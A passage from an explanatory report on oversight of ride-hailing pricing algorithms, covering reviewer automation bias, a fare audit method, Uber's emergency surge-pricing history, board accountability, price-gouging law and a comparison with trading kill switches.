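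The fine concerned closed accounts, so it does not establish that setting pay automatically breaks the same rule. Closing an account ends all of a driver's income from the app, whereas one low fare may cost the driver a pound or two. A lasting cut in hourly pay is harder to dismiss as minor, although no single decision causes it.

Companies can apply the Amsterdam court's reasoning to their own reviews of fares and pay. Suppose reviewers uphold the software in all 5,000 disputes they handle in a month, and an independent team then re-examines a random sample and finds that 4% of the decisions were wrong. The reviewers should have overturned the software in about 200 disputes. Because they never did, the company has no effective human review, even though it employs reviewers.

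### Why reviewers defer to software

People often defer to software even when they have permission to overrule it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and found that people overlook a system's failures most often when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and training did not reliably prevent them. A fare reviewer with a long queue and a target for closing cases has the same competing demands on their attention.

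Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He warned that promising oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame to the staff who operate it. Green studied government, but a company could also use its reviewers to make faulty pricing look acceptable and to take the blame for it.

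There is also evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

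A fare reviewer seldom has enough information to check a price. If the screen shows only "$34" and the note "high demand", the reviewer has to trust the price. The reviewer also needs the normal fare, the surge multiplier, the estimated time and distance, and the prices that other riders saw for the same trip in the same few minutes. With that information, even someone without expertise can see that one rider paid $34 while nine others paid about $24.

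The company should also check whether its reviewers use this information. It could add 50 fares with known errors to the queue each month without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers correct only 20, they are missing 60% of these errors, and the company should look at their workload and screens before blaming them.

### An audit of matched trips

Neither Uber nor Lyft has published a procedure for auditing everyday fares. The following one is a recommendation, and its figures are illustrative.

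The auditor first groups the company's stored quotes for the same service and destination that were requested in the same minute from points within 50 metres of each other. For each quote, the auditor records the base fare, any discount and the final price separately, because a large discount could otherwise hide an unfair base fare.

The next step is to choose a comparison. One useful choice is between riders who usually accept the first price and riders who often reject it, because a model that learned to exploit willingness to pay would charge the first group more. The auditor pairs one rider from each group on the same trip and calculates the percentage difference in their base fares. Suppose 10,000 pairs show that riders who accept quickly pay 3% more on average, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 15%:

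standard error = 15% ÷ √10,000 = 0.15%

95% interval = 3% ± 1.96 × 0.15% = about 2.7% to 3.3%

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 pairs, the interval would run from −2.4% to 8.4%, so the auditor could not rule out a difference of zero. A few dozen volunteers can therefore expose large gaps, but not small ones that affect millions of trips.

Escalation should depend on the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a large but uncertain result does not set off an alarm. The threshold should be somewhat above zero, because an auditor who makes 40 comparisons will find about two significant at the 95% level even if no real differences exist. Repeating a worrying comparison on new data removes most of these false alarms.

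| Lower end of the interval | Who receives the result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | Pricing team | The auditor repeats the comparison next month |
| Above 1% | Head of audit, who does not report to the pricing team | The auditor repeats it on new data within a week, and the pricing team explains the gap in writing |
| Above 2% in both tests | Executive responsible for pricing | The executive removes the cause or restores an earlier model, and the company refunds riders |

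In the example, the first result of 2.7% would go to the head of audit, and a similar result the following week would go to the executive. The overcharge on a $20 fare is 60 cents, so if it affected two million trips in a month, the refund would be $1.2 million. The head of audit should be able to take the matter to the board if the executive does nothing. Evidence of unlawful discrimination should go to the executive and the company's lawyers at once, whatever the size of the gap.

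The pricing team will often have an innocent explanation for a fare gap, such as longer pick-ups for one group. The auditor can test it by comparing only trips with similar pick-up times. But an adjustment can hide the problem. If fares are higher in poorer neighbourhoods, adjusting for neighbourhood removes the gap from the results even though riders there still pay more. The report should therefore give the result before and after each adjustment.

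The auditor needs to check more than the average error, which is zero if a model overcharges half of a group by 10% and undercharges the other half by 10%. The auditor can also count the quotes that are more than 10% above the median for their matched trip. Unlike the gap between the highest and lowest prices, this count barely changes when a few records are wrong.

An audit of driver pay can match trips by distance, duration, area and hour. It should report the company's average cut, median cut and share of total fares. It should also track pay for all the time drivers are logged in. If a 5% fall in a year, after inflation, had triggered escalation, an executive would have been told about the 14% drop in this pay in the British study, but not the 3% drop in pay for time spent on jobs. Workers' representatives should receive these results too, and more often than every two years.

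Complaints can help the auditor decide where to look. For example, if riders in one district complain about 12 fares in every 10,000 trips, compared with four elsewhere, the auditor would check matched trips there first. A low complaint rate proves little, since riders rarely know what anyone else paid, so the auditor should also check some districts at random.

When a complaint succeeds, the company should also look for other people with the same problem. If a reviewer finds that the software charged a rider a $4 airport fee on a trip that never went near the airport, the company can search its records for every similar trip and refund those riders too.

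## Leadership responsibility and legal enforcement

Senior executives, including the chief executive, and the board of directors are responsible for deciding what the company's prices should achieve and how much money it will give up to prevent harm. An auditor can show that a pricing rule overcharges people, and a shift leader can cap fares for an evening, but neither can make those decisions. Shareholders elect the board to supervise the executives.

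### Decisions that belong to senior leaders

The pricing team judges its success by the purpose of the pricing system. Every emergency cap looks like a loss if executives judge the team by revenue. If they judge it by waiting times, a multiplier of 4.0 that shortens the queue looks like a success, even when the people paying it are fleeing an attack. Leaders can settle this conflict in advance with a written rule that puts affordable fares ahead of both revenue and waiting times in an emergency.

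Leaders also have to decide how much harm to accept, since no company can cap fares the instant a bomb goes off. If a company allows up to ten minutes to override surge pricing and riders book ten trips a minute, about 100 riders could book at surge prices in each emergency. A five-minute limit would halve that number but require more staff or cause more false alarms.

Staff on duty need authority to forgo revenue. In the earlier example, capping fares while paying drivers at surge rates cost the company $18,000 an hour. A shift leader authorized to forgo up to $5,000 would need an executive's approval within 17 minutes. A $100,000 limit would last about five and a half hours, enough time to reach an executive at night.

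Round-the-clock cover is expensive, so leaders have to approve the staffing too. A week has 168 hours. If each employee works 40 hours and spends a fifth of them on leave or training:

people needed per post = 168 ÷ (40 × 0.8) = 5.25

A centre with a shift leader and two analysts always on duty needs about 16 people, and four such centres need 63. Removing the second analyst would save about five salaries at each centre, but nobody would then be free to confirm a report while the first analyst watched for other reports.

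Repeated failures also need attention from senior leaders. A city manager may see one bad night, while head office can see that the same delay occurred in three cities.

### Kalanick's record and the JFK strike

VentureBeat reported that Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and its chief executive until 2017, repeatedly defended surge pricing by arguing that it put more drivers on the road at busy times. When Uber agreed to emergency price caps with New York's attorney general in July 2014, Kalanick endorsed them, saying they balanced the availability of transport with "community expectations of affordability during disasters". He also called the agreement a model for technology companies and regulators.

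The policy Kalanick endorsed covered only American cities. After the Sydney siege five months later, Uber promised to standardise a global policy, which suggests that it did not yet have one. Its leaders had accepted that surge pricing could be wrong in an emergency but had not applied that conclusion everywhere the company operated.

In January 2017, Uber drew criticism for turning off surge pricing at New York's John F. Kennedy (JFK) airport. On the 28th, protesters gathered there to oppose President Donald Trump's order blocking some Middle Eastern travellers and refugees. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents many immigrant drivers, called a work stoppage at the airport from 6 to 7 p.m. in support of the protest. At 7:36 p.m., according to *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged ‘Strikebreaking’ During Immigration Protests* (Morris, 2017), Uber's New York account announced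 on Twitter that it was turning off surge pricing for trips at JFK.

Critics accused Uber of trying to undermine the strike or profit from it. A spokesman told Fortune magazine that Uber had turned off surge pricing to avoid profiting from the extra demand. Extra demand was likely because restrictions on the AirTrain, which links the airport to the subway, had left some protesters relying on Uber. Morris points out that high fares could have led people to accuse Uber of suppressing the protest or making money from it.

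Sources disagree about when Uber switched off surge pricing. Business Insider says it did so halfway through the strike to attract more riders. Morris dates the tweet announcing the change to 7:36 p.m., 36 minutes after the strike was due to end, and the time encoded in the tweet's identification number confirms this. Both accounts could be correct if staff changed the price before they announced it, but only Uber's internal log could show that.

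The hashtag #DeleteUber spread that night. So many people tried to leave that Uber automated account deletion (Rahim, 2017, *Uber Is Making It Easier to Delete the App*). By the following Friday, more than 200,000 customers had deleted their accounts, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest* (Shen, 2017). Uber later wrote in its public filings that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" had stopped using its platform within days, a count that may include people who kept their accounts.

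The boycott had other causes besides the override. Kalanick sat on an economic advisory council to Trump, and many customers connected the decision about JFK with that role. Lyft gave angry customers an obvious alternative by announcing a $1 million donation to the American Civil Liberties Union, which was fighting the order in court. Kalanick had left the council by 8 February, when Fortune (2017) published a commentary on the campaign. Because the numbers measure the damage from the whole episode, nobody can say how many people would have left over the price change alone.

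Uber's New York agreement was still in force, and it covered strikes. If this stoppage qualified, Uber could have applied the agreement's cap, which still allowed some surge pricing. That decision would have been easier to defend because Uber had accepted the rule in 2014. Instead, it removed surge pricing altogether and advertised the change, so it appeared to be making a choice about this particular strike. Some criticism was probably unavoidable, since even a modest cap would have made Uber more attractive to riders while taxis were unavailable.

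The usual advice to act first needs an exception for labour disputes and political protests. A shift leader should still apply the standard cap on their own authority, because stranded riders need it whatever the cause. An executive should decide whether to go further, and should approve any public announcement after consulting someone who understands the dispute. Uber had time for this consultation because the taxi drivers had announced the hours of their stoppage beforehand.

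### Central control under Khosrowshahi

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick later in 2017, and about a year after that Uber made a central team responsible for emergency decisions. According to Edelstein, the team would also review possible overcharges and arrange refunds. Edelstein wrote that the next major disaster would be the real test.

Even after Khosrowshahi's reform, riders in Sydney in 2023 waited about as long for a price cap as Londoners had in 2017 under the old arrangement. The reform gave trained staff the clear authority that had been missing during the 2014 siege, but they could make little use of it until they knew about the rail failure. The later agreement with New South Wales dealt with that problem in one state. Uber's leaders should have asked which other cities had the same problem, and the company has not said whether they asked.

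### Who answers for pricing now

Large American companies describe their boards' duties in a proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. A chart in Uber's *2026 Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists ten areas that the board oversees. They include artificial intelligence, driver and courier well-being, user safety and the regulatory environment, but not pricing.

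The full board receives regular updates on AI. The chief privacy officer reports to the board at least once a year and may cover the risks of governing AI. The audit committee, a smaller group of directors, hears from the chief ethics, compliance and security officer. That title suggests the regional security centres might report to this officer, but the chart does not show them. A slow response to a bombing could therefore be a matter of safety, security, regulation or AI, and an executive in any of those areas could reasonably assume that someone else would report it.

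Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026*, which covers the United States, gives more detail about the company's managers. Senior groups from its technology, legal and compliance departments, including an AI Law and Ethics Council, set policy for high-risk systems. Other staff keep a list of high-risk models and coordinate assessments of their effects, and a Marketplace Fairness Team considers whether the models are fair. Uber regularly reviews its pricing algorithms, with advice from local operations teams. It says critical models affecting safety or earnings receive stricter monitoring. A model that sets driver pay should meet that description, but one that sets only the rider's fare may not. The report names no executive accountable for prices and does not explain whether the council can stop a pricing model.

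Lyft (2026) discloses less. According to its April proxy statement, the audit committee reviews legal compliance, cybersecurity and the company's risk management system, while management handles daily operational risks. The descriptions of the committees' duties and of risk oversight do not mention pricing, algorithms or AI. However, the audit committee already maintains a way for employees to report questionable accounting anonymously, which Lyft could extend to questionable fares. Committee member Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist, is also well qualified to question figures on driver pay.

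According to Grab's *ESG Report 2025* (2026), an AI Governance Task Force reviews AI applications before launch and considers extra controls for riskier ones. The task force draws on cybersecurity, data governance, privacy, public affairs and legal staff, but Grab does not mention its pricing or operations teams. One of the company's principles is to "enable manual intervention", though Grab does not say who may intervene in a fare. Its board receives reports on platform safety, privacy and ethics every quarter and on driver and merchant welfare twice a year, but the schedule does not list pricing.

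Outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible when an override fails at any of the three companies. Directors may still discuss fares often, since public lists of duties leave out much of what a board does. Each company could make responsibility clear by naming one executive for pricing and one board committee to which that person reports. Uber's head of safety already reports to the board on deaths and serious assaults, so the simplest first step there would be to add failures to cap fares in an emergency to that report. Shareholders can also press for change. Lyft must receive proposals for its 2027 proxy materials by 11 December 2026.

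### How price-gouging laws apply to software

Using software to set fares does not exempt a company from a price-gouging law. New York applied its law to surge pricing in the 2014 agreement. According to National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Announces Proposed Rules Targeting Price Gouging*, the law covers goods and services that are "vital and necessary" for health, safety and welfare, so a company could argue that some journeys don't qualify. The law also applies only during disruptions, so it does not cover a rule that overcharges riders by 2% on ordinary days.

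Newsday reported that New York's price gouging law set no figure for an excessive price. In 2020 the state legislature gave the attorney general power to write detailed rules, and in March 2023 Attorney General Letitia James proposed several. Her office's *Attorney General James Announces Price Gouging Rules* sets out the main ones. Under the proposals, a price increase above 10% during a disruption could count as gouging unless the company had records of higher costs to justify it. Companies with at least 30% of a market could not increase their profit margins during a disruption.

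Ride-hailing prices change too often for a simple comparison with "the price before", so the office proposed a special benchmark for dynamic pricing. Investigators could use the median price for the same service at the same time one week before the disruption. Suppose a trip has a normal fare of $20 and its median price a week earlier was $22:

10% threshold = $22 × 1.10 = $24.20

Under the 2014 formula, with a cap of 2.8, the same trip could cost $56. The proposal would have exposed Uber to an investigation at less than half the price the earlier agreement allowed. The new benchmark is also harder to manipulate, since four expensive evenings in two months would not raise it. But one week is a small sample, so the median would be unusually high if a concert ended nearby at that hour, and a quiet route might have no matching trips.

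A defence based on costs is hard to assess in ride-hailing, because a company's largest cost is often the driver's pay, which the company sets itself. If the fare for a trip rises from $22 to $40 and the company keeps 25%, the driver's pay rises by $13.50 and the company's share rises from $5.50 to $10. The company could present the $13.50 as a cost and say that its margin had stayed at 25%. A rule meant to stop companies profiting from a disaster should specify whether it measures the margin as a percentage or in dollars.

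Troutman Pepper's *New York AG Proposes Rules to Strengthen Price Gouging Law* (2023) lists fines of $500 to $25,000 and possible repayments to customers. The total fine depends on whether the state counts each trip as a separate violation. For 400 trips, separate fines would total between $200,000 and $10 million. If the state imposed a single $25,000 fine, a company that had gained $90,000, or $4.50 on each of 20,000 trips, could pay it and keep most of the gain.

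The proposals were open to public comment for 60 days, after which the attorney general's office could adopt or revise them. New York has adopted further price-gouging rules since the 2014 agreement expired, but it is unclear whether the one-week benchmark for dynamic pricing was adopted as proposed. Companies should check the current text before building the 2023 figures into software. Either way, they should store enough past quotes to make the comparison.

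### American proposals in 2026

Lawmakers in Washington have turned to the use of personal data to set prices. In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, asking for documents on the company's pricing algorithms. The committee cited a *Washington Post* journalist's finding that Lyft's prices for identical rides differed by an average of 13% from one customer to the next. The journalist had tested 80 Uber and Lyft rides, a much smaller test than the one Consumer Reports carried out that spring.

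James Comer, the committee's chairman, wrote that the committee supported AI tools that match prices to demand, so the inquiry does not oppose surge pricing itself. He gave Lyft two weeks to produce records of the algorithms' effect on revenue, the data they use and the company's internal justification for charging people differently. The committee cannot set fares by letter, but a company's leaders should be able to answer such questions from records they already hold. Failing to record why two riders pay different prices is both a management failure and a legal risk.

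A District of Columbia bill by councilmember Brianne Nadeau would prohibit fare discrimination based on surveillance, require drivers to have more insurance and shorten waits for wheelchair-accessible cars. Dil (2026) reported in *As D.C. weighs rideshare reform, Uber warns of higher fares* that Uber planned to oppose many of the bill's provisions at a hearing on 19 October. The company predicted that fares would rise by 10% in the first year. It blamed the cost of insurance and stricter requirements for new drivers, which it said would cause thousands to leave and make surge pricing more frequent.

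Uber's prediction could be right about those provisions, though the company has an interest in a high estimate. The prediction is not a reason to reject the ban on surveillance-based fares. Uber says it does not use personal data to set individual prices, and if that is true, the ban should cost it almost nothing. The council could vote on the ban separately if the insurance rules prove too expensive.

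At the time of the hearing, it was uncertain whether Nadeau had enough votes. The council's two-year session ends at the turn of the year, and bills that have not passed by then have to start again. LegiScan's *Washington D.C. Legislature* lists a separate proposal, Bill 26-667, that would prohibit algorithmic pricing of consumer goods. The bill's one-line summary mentions goods but not services, so it may not cover rides. Neither proposal, as described, would set a deadline for capping fares in an emergency.

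### A comparison with algorithmic trading

The European Union has detailed rules for algorithmic trading, another field in which software acts on prices faster than people can follow. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, an ability it calls "kill functionality". The firms must also assess their systems and controls every year in a report that internal auditors examine and senior management approves.

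| Requirement for trading firms | Equivalent for a ride-hailing company |
|---|---|
| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | One tested command that caps fares in a district or a whole city |
| Assess systems and controls every year | A yearly review of pricing models, caps and drills that the chief executive approves |
| Block orders outside set price limits | A permanent price cap in a program separate from the pricing model |
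| Alert staff within five seconds of a problem | An immediate alert when fares jump across several districts |

Requiring senior management to approve the yearly report would transfer especially well to ride-hailing, because an executive who has to sign a statement that the emergency cap works has a reason to ask when it was last tested.

Cancelling a fare is harder than cancelling a trading firm's orders. The firm can withdraw its orders and stop trading while other firms carry on. A rider outside a closed station still needs to get home, so a command that cancels a surge price also has to set a replacement price. A kill function also affects only orders that the market has not yet executed. A trip already booked at a surge price is like an executed order, so that rider needs a refund.

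Trading alerts detect problems that show up in market data, such as a flood of mistaken orders. Similar alerts would help with a software fault like the one in 2015, but they would help less during a siege, when the pricing system works as designed. Yearly assessments would be twice as frequent as the Platform Work Directive requires for automated decisions about driver pay.

Financial regulators can demand details of a firm's algorithms and controls. A fare assessment would have little effect unless transport regulators had the same power, because a company that checks itself in private can overlook its own failures.

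### Evidence for the board

Directors cannot supervise individual fares, so they need a short set of figures every quarter, with comparisons to earlier quarters. A presentation on responsible AI principles will not show them whether an override works. The results below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Result this quarter | What directors should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Override delays | Median 14 minutes, slowest 62 | Which step took longest in the slowest case? |
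| Missed emergencies | Staff opened no incident for 9 of 40 events | Did an alert arrive, and who received it? |
| Refunds | $21,000 of the $24,000 due paid within 48 hours | Who is still waiting, and why? |
| Audit results | Two unexplained fare gaps above 2% in repeated tests | Has the company removed the cause and repaid riders? |
| Overdue repairs | 3 of 11 actions late, one by five months | Which executive agreed to the deadline? |

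If managers measure the delay from when staff first learn of an emergency instead of from when it begins, the 62 minutes in the table could become five.

Someone outside the security centre should compile the list of 40 events from police notices, transport alerts and news reports. The centre's log contains only the emergencies it noticed, so a team that missed every emergency would appear to have a perfect record. An outside list matters even more if executives' bonuses depend on the median delay, because staff could improve that figure by not opening incidents in difficult cases.

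The board should see the cost of overrides alongside these figures, including payments to drivers and price caps that proved unnecessary. If a quarter has no false alarms, staff may be waiting for too much proof before they act. If overrides cost nothing in a quarter with several emergencies, directors should ask whether staff think they are allowed to spend money.

If an emergency exposes a fault that an earlier review had identified, the head of audit should tell the board within days rather than wait for the quarterly meeting, and should name the executive who was responsible for fixing it.
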